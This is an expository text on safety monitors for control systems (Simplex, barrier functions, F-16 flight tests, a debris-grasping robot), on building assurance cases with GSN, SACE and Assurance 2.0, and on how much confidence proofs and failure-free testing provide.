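The Simplex monitor would still allow full acceleration at 1 metre and would soon have to brake fully. The barrier function acts earlier and more smoothly, but keeps the vehicle a little further from the edge of the safe set. With a larger α, it intervenes later and more abruptly.

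The method requires that some available command always satisfy the rule, a condition much like the one for Simplex. Here, full braking always satisfies it, since it keeps h constant. Finding a suitable h is usually the hard part. The distance to the wall alone would not work as h, because braking changes the vehicle's speed first and its distance only later.

### Flights on an F-16

In September 2024, a US Air Force pilot tried to push the VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software, past the limits set by a safety filter. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 tests over five flights. They believe this was the first use of a method based on control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane.

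The filter does not solve the optimisation problem described above, because calculating the rate of change of h would take too much computing for a model of an aircraft. It simulates a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre, and takes h to be the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

`command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup`

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. λ rises smoothly as h falls and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. A level turn suits these tests because it takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. For the limits on g-force, the filter capped the command.

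| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured force went slightly over |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but bobbed up and down near them |
| A geofence (an invisible boundary in the airspace) | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
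| Geofence, altitude floor and g-force together | Tried repeatedly to break them over ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, again with slight excesses of g-force |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than the filter's simple model. A wider margin or a better model could correct this. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

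The tests are good evidence that the filter can withstand deliberate misuse by a pilot. They did not include a learned controller, which might push against the limits in other ways. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so tests by an independent team would be valuable.

### Monitoring a robot that grasps debris

A monitor can also be useful without a backup controller. In runtime verification, also called runtime checking, the monitor reports any violation of a formal property. It checks only the run that takes place, which is much easier than searching every state of a model but doesn't show whether other runs would violate the property.

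*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combines monitors with proofs for the space robot mentioned in the first section. The robot takes a depth image of a dead rocket motor, chooses where to grip its nozzle, grips it and pulls the motor closer. The software already existed when the team wrote the 20 requirements in FRETISH.

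For the parts of the software that filter the image and choose the grip, the team used Dafny, a language with contracts like those in SPARK. They used it to prove, for example, that the filtered image is never empty and that the program reports an error if it finds no possible grip. The proofs cover a Dafny version of the original Python program, with simplified versions of its library functions and exact arithmetic. To complete one proof, the team added a rule that returns the unfiltered image if the filter would remove every point. The proofs apply to the robot only if the Python program behaves the same way as the Dafny version.

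The team built monitors for eight requirements, including one they had also proved in Dafny. The monitor for the rule that the image must never be empty reports "satisfied so far" after each non-empty image, and the result becomes final when the run ends. A single empty image permanently violates the rule. The monitors read log files after each run, so they could detect a problem but not prevent it.

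To test the monitors, the researchers reduced the gripping force from 180 newtons to 40. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for gripping force and pulling distance both reported a violation. This was the only fault they injected, so the test provides little evidence about how many other faults the monitors would catch.

Two requirements that held in simulation failed on the physical robot:

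| Requirement | Original value | Problem on the hardware | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pull the target | 0.3 to 0.5 m | The arm's safety mode stopped it sooner | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Gripping force | 180 N | 180 N was the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach | 100 to 180 N |

The monitors were useful here because they revealed that the requirements did not suit the equipment. The robot then passed because the team relaxed the requirements. Relaxing them is reasonable if 100 newtons can hold real debris, but the team chose the new range from experiments on its test bench. A heavier or spinning target might need more force.

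Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact. Every test met this requirement because the researchers never set the target moving, but in orbit the robot would need some way to check that the target was still.

### Monitors that depend on faulty perception

The guarantees for Simplex and barrier functions assume that the monitor receives the true state of the system. If the monitor and the main controller get their obstacle data from the same neural network, neither will respond to a pedestrian the network misses. Bad data can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a navigation fault could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks for faulty components and does not intervene when it detects a fault in a system it relies on. The pilot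 is then without its protection until the fault clears.

Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this detector as a conventional program that groups the points from a laser scanner into objects. Because the program has no learned component, researchers could work out when it is certain to detect an object. For detection to be certain, an object at distance x must be at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings.

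This also limits how fast the car may drive. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the program will detect any object half a metre high within 20 metres. A car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h. At higher speeds, the car might detect the object too late to stop. It would have to drive more slowly to stop for a lower object, such as a person lying in the road.

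A perception component can also warn the monitor when its output is unreliable. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that it report "unknown" when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Their proposal for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models still includes a Simplex layer with a verified controller to take over. But a network that is confidently wrong would not report "unknown", so a separate sensor is still useful.

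### Interventions that nobody needed

A monitor that intervenes too often may soon be switched off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first priority, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. To find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

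Perception Simplex has a similar problem, because its only response is to stop the car completely. Synergistic Simplex is designed to avoid needless stops by letting the safety layer and the learned components exchange information. If the main controller proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limit that the action would break, and the controller proposes another. The safety layer takes over only if the new action is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action always meets the safety limits if the check is sound, a safe action is always available and the safety layer is operating in the conditions for which its designers verified it.

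Information can also flow the other way, as when the safety layer uses lane markings detected by a neural network to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Safety standards normally forbid this because an error in the network could make the safety layer ignore a real obstacle. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable under certain conditions. Lane detection and obstacle detection, for instance, do not use each other's output, so an error cannot pass from one to the other. But a common cause, such as low sun, could still affect both at once.

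### States with no safe fallback

Even a perfect monitor cannot help if the system is already outside the safe set. A child who runs out from between parked cars may put a car in that position even if its controller has given no bad command. Designers can reduce this risk by making the car drive more slowly wherever something could be hidden, so that it can handle a wider range of events. If a collision is unavoidable, the controller can still act to limit the damage, but the safety proof no longer applies.

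Some systems have no simple safe state. The TaxiNet guard can stop an aircraft on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Engineers can give such a system several backup manoeuvres and have it use the last one that still works. Auto ACAS, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, evaluates nine manoeuvres.

Several monitors may also trigger different manoeuvres at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most urgent danger first, much as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also cross a geofence, it avoids the ground first and may cross the geofence. A single system that handles both dangers together could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify one by one, but engineers must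 also verify the component that chooses between them.

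## How proofs become part of an assurance case

The team that built the rover may have a model-checking result for its controller, error rates for its obstacle detector and logs from its monitors. The owner of the site where it will work wants to know whether the rover as a whole is safe enough to use. An assurance case starts with the claim that it is and works down, step by step, to the evidence. Writing out the steps lets a reviewer see what each proof contributes and what else must be true for the proof to support the claim.

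### A small case for the rover

Engineers can write an assurance case in ordinary prose, but in a long one readers lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Many teams therefore draw the argument as a tree. The safety researcher Tim Kelly developed the best-known notation for this, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, list its six main elements:

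| Element | What it records |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim about the system |
| Strategy | The reasoning that breaks a goal down into smaller goals |
| Solution | Evidence that supports a goal directly |
| Context | Information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true |
| Justification | The reason why a goal or strategy is acceptable |

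The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has the same basic structure but calls a goal a "claim", a strategy an "argument" and a solution "evidence".

Suppose the rover works on a fenced gravel site and its hazard analysis lists two hazards, hitting an obstacle and leaving the site. In GSN, a short case might look like this:

- Goal 1: The rover is acceptably safe to operate on the site.
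  - Context: The site is level and dry, and the rover's top speed is 1 m/s.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the hazard analysis.
  - Assumption: The hazard analysis is complete.
  - Goal 2: The rover stops before it hits an obstacle.
    - Goal 4: obstacle_near is true whenever an obstacle is within 3 metres. Solution: tests of the laser scanner.
    - Goal 5: Whenever obstacle_near is true, the controller orders a stop by its next step. Solution: the model-checking result.
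    - Goal 6: The rover comes to rest within half a metre of the order. Solution: brake tests.
  - Goal 3: The rover stays on the site. (A full case would develop this too.)

If the controller takes a step every half second, the rover may travel half a metre before the controller reads the scanner, another half metre before it orders the stop, and half a metre while braking. The total is 1.5 metres, half the distance at which the scanner detects the obstacle. The proof supports only one of the three goals in this calculation, and the other two depend on tests.

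Even Goal 5 needs more than the model checker's result. Four further claims, often called side claims, have to be true as well:

| Side claim | How it could be false for the rover | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The property captures the requirement | The formula allows the rover to drive on after a brief stop | A review by the people who wrote the requirement, using sample runs |
| The model matches the code | The programmer corrected the rule for restarting in the model but not in the program | Generating one from the other, or running both on the same inputs |
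| The assumptions hold in use | An overloaded computer skips a control step | Timing tests and a monitor |
| The tool is sound | A bug makes the model checker overlook some states | A second tool, or a separate program that checks the proof |

The last of these is easy to take for granted, but two of the tools at VNN-COMP 2025 reported false proofs.

### Verification in the SACE process

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes a process for building a whole case of this kind. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

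1. Define what the system will do by itself, and where.
2. Identify the scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm.
3. Specify a way of operating that keeps the risk in those scenarios acceptable.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design preserves them.
6. Find and manage failures that could be hazardous.
7. Keep the system safe when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.
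8. Verify that it meets the safety requirements.

Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, an argument template that a team fills in for its own system. The team repeats the work on requirements, design, failures and verification at each level of detail, from the whole system down to its subsystems. To show that a requirement is met, the team can provide evidence at one level, break the requirement down further at the next, or do both.

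Formal methods enter at stage 8, when the team chooses testing, formal verification or a combination, and has to justify the choice. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal verification with caution for autonomous systems, and together with testing, because the model's simplifications are harder to defend when the system and its surroundings are more complicated.

Their pattern for formal verification includes most of the rover's side claims. Besides presenting the result, the team must argue that the formal properties represent the intent of the safety requirement, that the model represents the system and its environment, and that the analysis is trustworthy. The evidence for the first two is a verification plan, in which engineers explain why they chose the properties and the model's simplifications. This evidence consists of reasons rather than measurements, so its strength depends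 on how closely someone examines those reasons.

SACE covers only the work before deployment and assumes that somebody has already decided what level of safety is acceptable. A separate York guide covers learned components.

### Credit for proofs in aviation

Aviation has rules for when a proof can replace tests. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for developers to test the software against its requirements. For critical software, they must also measure how much of the code the tests run. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published a supplement, DO-333, that allows developers to meet some of these objectives with formal analysis. Certifiers call this giving credit for the proof, and developers can then skip the tests it replaces.

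To earn the credit, developers have to show that their notation has an exact mathematical meaning, that the method is sound and that the assumptions are justified. With testing, engineers who measure which code their tests run may discover code that no requirement calls for. A proof runs no code, so under DO-333 developers must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program has no surplus code or unintended data flows. If they proved a property of the source code, they must also show that it still holds for the compiled program.

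Proofs can reduce the amount of testing, although some tests on the actual computer always remain. For the A380's software, Airbus used proofs to replace some of the unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Proofs could also replace some tests of the rover controller's three rules, but the scanner and brakes would still need physical tests.

### Generating evidence for robot software

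Engineers traditionally run a verification tool separately and then refer to its result in the case. If the software changes and nobody repeats the check, the case contains evidence about an older version. Yan and colleagues automated most of this work for robots modelled in RoboChart, the diagram language introduced earlier. Their process has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites each requirement using one of nine templates in Kapture, a commercial requirements tool.
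2. A program turns the result into an assertion, a formal statement that a verification tool can check.
3. One of three tools checks the assertion. FDR is a model checker that compares the sequences of events a model can produce with those a specification allows. PRISM handles probabilities, and Isabelle is a theorem prover.
4. Another program finds the claim that the result bears on and attaches the result to it, replacing any earlier one.

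Engineers still do the last step by hand for Isabelle. The assurance case also includes failed checks, to reflect the software's current state, but it omits their counterexamples, so an engineer has to go back to the verification tool to find out what went wrong.

The researchers applied the process to 12 requirements in four case studies:

| System | Number | What the requirements cover | Tool |
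|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 3 | The probability of running out of power, the average number of moves before that happens, and whether the robot can avoid getting stuck | PRISM |
| High-voltage controller of a painting robot | 4 | Following the chosen voltage, two kinds of shutdown when the power supply fails, and being able to reach normal operation | FDR |
| Safety monitor of an underwater vehicle | 1 | Never reaching a deadlock, a state from which it cannot continue | Isabelle |
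| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | 4 | Answering requests for images, being able to reach its planning state, and never getting stuck in a deadlock or in endless internal activity | FDR |

PRISM confirmed that the mail robot meets its limit on running out of power for each of the eight offices it serves, taking about 40 seconds per office. Isabelle proved that the underwater vehicle's monitor never deadlocks, which FDR could not have checked directly because the monitor's model contains real numbers. Where researchers had written assertions by hand in earlier projects, the generated assertions gave the same pass or fail results.

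These examples show that the process works on small models. How much a passed check adds to the case depends on the requirement, and those for the mail robot are weak. They support a top-level requirement that the robot deliver the mail, but the first requires only that the probability of running out of power at each office be below 0.5. A robot certain to run out of power, with a probability of one in eight at each office, would pass. The second requires an average of more than eight moves before the battery is empty. If the battery starts with 20 units and each move uses one, as Yan and colleagues describe, the robot can't run out in fewer than 20 moves.

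The templates can also make a requirement look stronger than it is. In another of the paper's examples, a robot searches for dangerous gas, and its requirement in Kapture is that when the gas signal occurs, the signal to drop a warning flag "shall also be seen". The assertion only restricts what may happen between the two signals, though a reader would expect it to mean that the robot must drop the flag. Because FDR compares sequences of events that do occur, a robot that did nothing after detecting the gas would satisfy the assertion. The researchers chose this kind of check because they were concentrating on safety properties, and they acknowledge that it doesn't force the second event to happen. A separate check for deadlock closes part of the gap, but an assessor who read only the English sentence would still think the proof showed more than it does.

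Other requirements do not fit the templates. The FDR templates cannot express that one event must immediately follow another, and they are poorly suited to conditions that involve calculations with several variables. The PRISM templates cannot express a probability nested inside another.

Yan and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to enter a requirement into Kapture, compared with 3 to 10 minutes to write an assertion by hand and another 1 to 2 to update the assurance case. On these figures, a team might save little or nothing the first time. It saves time later because it can repeat every check after a change to the software without rewriting anything, unless the requirements have changed too.

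### Keeping a case up to date

An assurance case can also go out of date when the world changes, even if the software stays the same. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for maintaining the case throughout a system's life. Its example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one.

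The researchers have built the first part of the framework, which covers the work before deployment. They used FDR to check, for instance, that the safety controller never deadlocks, and wrote 17 properties about the mission and the controller for PRISM to check. Whenever an engineer saves the file that contains the PRISM properties, the program PRISM2GSN reruns the checks and rebuilds the part of the assurance case based on them. The new argument has one goal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. Engineers link the FDR results by hand.

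One of the 17 properties shows what this automation leaves to people. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula is:

`P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]`

This means that, with probability 1, the radiation will at some point be at the warning level while the robot is in cautious mode. A correct controller would fail the check if the robot might complete its mission without meeting raised radiation. A controller that reacted only to the first warning could pass. PRISM2GSN would copy either result into the case. The argument it generates has no goal requiring an engineer to justify the formula, which is the first of the rover's side claims.

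The other two parts of the framework are still proposals. During operation, monitors would check the assumptions behind each goal. If a proof assumed that sensor readings arrived without gaps and a monitor recorded a gap, the goal would be marked as reopened. After a software update, engineers would use links between the goals and the models to find which results they could no longer rely on. Each goal would also include an estimate of the work needed to replace its evidence, so the team could automatically repeat the checks that take little work and plan the rest. Somebody would still have to decide whether the robot could keep working while a goal was open.

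### Assurance 2.0

Tools like these supply evidence at the bottom of an assurance case, but a mistake in the argument above it can make that evidence useless. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for the argument. They mainly object that in many assurance cases the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true.

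In the first step of the rover argument, dealing with each listed hazard makes the rover safe only if the list is complete and the hazards create no new danger in combination. Both conditions become side claims that need evidence. When engineers can't yet supply it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim to record that something is missing, so that work can continue without anyone overlooking the gap.

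To make the steps easier to check, they allow only five kinds, called blocks:

| Block | What it does | Example from the rover's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | Say what "acceptably safe" means on this site |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Consider each hazard separately |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something equivalent | Infer that the code has a property from a proof about the model |
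| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Get 1.5 metres from the speed, delays and braking distance |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | Accept the model checker's report |

Every block has its own side conditions. For example, an engineer who uses substitution to get from the model to the code has to explain why the two are equivalent.

The second main idea is an organised search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step. One defeater in the rover's assurance case is that the calculation of 1.5 metres assumes obstacles stand still, but a person might walk towards the rover at 1.5 m/s. The rover needs about two seconds to stop, one for the delays and one for braking. In that time the person covers 3 metres and the rover 1.5, so they would collide if the scanner detected the person only 3 metres away.

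The team could respond by extending the detection distance to 5 metres or by keeping people off the site. It would then record the defeater and the response, much as safety engineers log hazards. Some doubts will remain, such as whether a deer might jump the fence. Bloomfield and Rushby call these residual doubts if the team has knowingly accepted them. Their standard, indefeasibility, requires that the team has examined every doubt it knows of and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, but it does not require certainty.

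They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. "The system passed 1,000 tests" is weak evidence of reliability, because even a poor system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures in between. "The system passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others" is much stronger evidence. Likewise, a proof that holds only vacuously, because obstacle_near never becomes true in the model, is no evidence that the controller works.

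### Cases that confirm what people already believe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

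In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the more general criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Because of this confirmation bias, she argued, analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a natural concern and offer their search for defeaters as the remedy. They also suggest that a separate team could write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system. But they warn that a fully independent team might structure its argument so differently that many of its objections would be irrelevant.

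These ideas address Leveson's criticism in principle. It is less clear whether they work in practice, because the 2020 paper reports only "some success" in training engineers and in research projects, and does not compare the new cases with conventional ones. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the people involved did not take the task seriously, and a team with that attitude could fill in a list of defeaters just as carelessly.

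Formal verification reduces bias in the search for violations, because a model checker searches regardless of what the engineers hope to find. But engineers still choose the property and the assumptions, and a bad choice can let through a faulty controller, such as Selvaraj's, which never brakes.

### Doubts about formalising the argument

Some researchers would also write the assurance case's argument in formal logic, so that a computer could check each step. Patrick Graydon asked in a 2015 paper whether such formal arguments were "a solution in search of a problem", and found that their supporters had offered little evidence that the benefits would justify the cost.

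A computer can check whether Goal 2 follows from Goals 4, 5 and 6, but not whether the scanner tests were realistic. Unrealistic tests are more likely to cause problems than a mistake in the logic. Writing the argument in formulas may also exclude some of the best reviewers, such as the site manager who knows that people take a short cut past the rover.

Supporters can reply that formalising a step exposes hidden assumptions. To prove Goal 2, the team would have had to state how fast an obstacle could move, and so would have discovered the problem of the walking person. Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. They want the argument to be structured like a proof but written in ordinary language, with starting points that are reasonable, not certain. This keeps the case readable and encourages people to look for missing assumptions, but it relies on human reviewers to notice them.

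### Drafting cases by machine

Software can now draft the argument as well as supply the evidence. In the Clarissa project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, Bloomfield and his colleagues built an assistant that assembles CAE cases from reusable theories. Each theory is a general account of what must be true for a certain kind of claim to hold, such as the claim that a test campaign is sound. They hoped to produce cases faster and with fewer errors, and to let reviewers concentrate on the theories instead of reading every line.

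Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, presents these benefits as hypotheses and lists ways they could fail. A language model may produce a plausible but wrong argument whose errors reviewers find hard to detect. A suitable theory may not exist, or may be as hard to understand as the case it replaces. Reviewers who receive a finished case may discuss and challenge it less than if they had worked through the argument themselves. A generated case may be consistent but have little connection with how people really use the system. Bloomfield says his analysis addresses part of a critique NASA published in 2025, which faulted proposals to use language models in assurance cases for lacking a rationale.

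The first of these worries seems realistic, because most of the errors made by Quansah and Bonnah's requirements translator passed its automatic checks. Turning a requirement into a formula is a small task compared with drafting a whole case, and a computer can compare the result with a reference formula. Most of the judgements in an assurance case have no such reference.

More broadly, Bloomfield worries that a team could have a complete case that nobody understands. He points out that safety cases in the British nuclear industry are supposed to show that people understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for them. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand a complicated system until they have to explain it step by step. A fluent document can add to this overconfidence. If a tool writes the case, the team also doesn't gain the understanding that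 comes from writing it, which it may need later when something has to change.

He therefore proposes two additions. The first, an Understanding Basis, would be an argument that the people involved understand enough to make a particular decision. In the second, a Personal Understanding Statement, each of them would explain what they understand, how they know it and what doubts they still have. Reviews would include pauses and questions to stop people from simply accepting what a tool has produced. Organisers could also give reviewers a plausible case with a hidden flaw, or ask them to defend the argument without the tool.

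Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and has not yet tested it in trials. It would add to the cost of a review, and a personal statement could become one more form to fill in. Reviewers would find it harder to give a routine answer to a direct question about the argument. For example, a reviewer who approved the rover should be able to explain why a detection distance of 3 metres is enough for a boulder but not for a person walking towards the rover.

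## How much confidence a proof adds

A reviewer who accepts the rover's assurance case still has to decide how much confidence its proof adds. One way is to ask how confident anyone could be from testing alone.

### What failure-free testing shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials that a system with rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

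`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p`

To show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For passenger aircraft, a common target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But showing by testing alone that the target is met would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

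Running many copies at once does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

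Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. If a system runs for t hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours, the chance of lasting another million is about one in 1,000. Anyone who expects a million hours after so short a test must have had strong reasons to expect it beforehand, which a proof might supply.

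### What road fleets now provide

Fatal road accidents are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but they are still too rare for testing before deployment to show that driverless cars are safe enough. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

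By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost the smaller of these distances (275 million miles), according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But a local news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate includes such cases too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

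The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied 50 million of the earlier miles and found 81 per cent fewer. It also found that in Austin the cars' overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

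These figures apply to limited conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers places where it rarely snows. The software has also changed since Waymo began counting in 2019. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Above all, fleet data become available only after someone has decided to put the cars on the road.

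### The probability of perfection

Test results show how often software fails, while a proof gives a reason to believe that the software has no faults of a certain kind. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine these two kinds of evidence. They call a component "perfect" if it will never cause a critical failure. Nobody can be certain that a component is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is.

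The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The second system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels can underestimate how often both fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and all the failures occur among the hardest 1 per cent of demands, where each channel fails one time in ten. Even if the channels fail independently on those demands, they fail together on one demand in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

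Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for the second channel. Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. If A works, the system is safe.
2. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
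4. Whether B has a fault somewhere does not depend on which demand arrives. When pA and pB are known, a failure of A on a hard demand therefore does not make a fault in B more likely, and the probabilities multiply.

`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB`

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

In practice, assessors have only estimates of pA and pB, and the same doubt may affect both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if they prove justified:

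`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB`

| C | pA | pB | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

In the second row, A is ten times better and the doubt about B is 100 times smaller, but the bound only halves because C has not changed. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 0.00001 for common causes.

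The result holds only if each channel can make the system safe by itself and the two share almost nothing. Assessors must also estimate pA from tests that resemble real demands. If they find a fault in B, the claim of perfection has failed, so they cannot repair the fault and keep their estimate, and the channel needs replacing. The bound covers only failures to act. A backup that stops a car for no reason may cause a crash, and Littlewood and Rushby calculate that risk separately.

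They also distinguish a valid proof from perfection, because a proof is relative to a specification that may be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send its commands. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The designers had specified the wrong rules for deciding whether a computer was healthy, and a proof that the software followed those rules would not have revealed the mistake.

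For a driverless car, A could be the main controller with its neural networks, and B a simple verified monitor that can stop the car. The monitor might plausibly be perfect at stopping for any object at least half a metre high within 20 metres. It could not plausibly be perfect at never hitting a person, because someone lying in the road may be less than half a metre high. A narrower safety property makes it easier to believe that B is perfect, but leaves A to handle more of the hazards.

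### Five ways for a proof-based claim to be wrong

To estimate pB, an assessor has to consider everything that might be wrong with a claim based on a proof. The table gives invented probabilities for the rover's four side claims and for the requirement.

| Part of the claim | How it might be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody considered people walking towards the rover | 4% |
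| Specification | The formula allows the rover to drive on after a brief stop | 2% |
| Model | The program differs from the model, or rounds numbers that the model treats as exact | 1% |
| Assumptions about the environment | The ground is too slippery for the assumed braking, a problem that also affects safe following distances | 5% |
| Tool | The model checker overlooks a state | 0.1% |

The chance that at least one of the five parts is wrong must be between 5 per cent, the largest single figure, and 12.1 per cent, the sum of all five. If the parts are independent, it is 11.6 per cent. A flawless model checker would reduce this only to 11.5 per cent. Halving the doubt about the environment, the largest of the five, would reduce it to 9.3 per cent, but no tool can prove that part.

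A doubt about the requirement is even more damaging in a two-channel system because it affects both channels. It therefore belongs in C, which no other probability reduces. If C were 4 per cent, the bound could not fall below 4 per cent, however good the proof about B.

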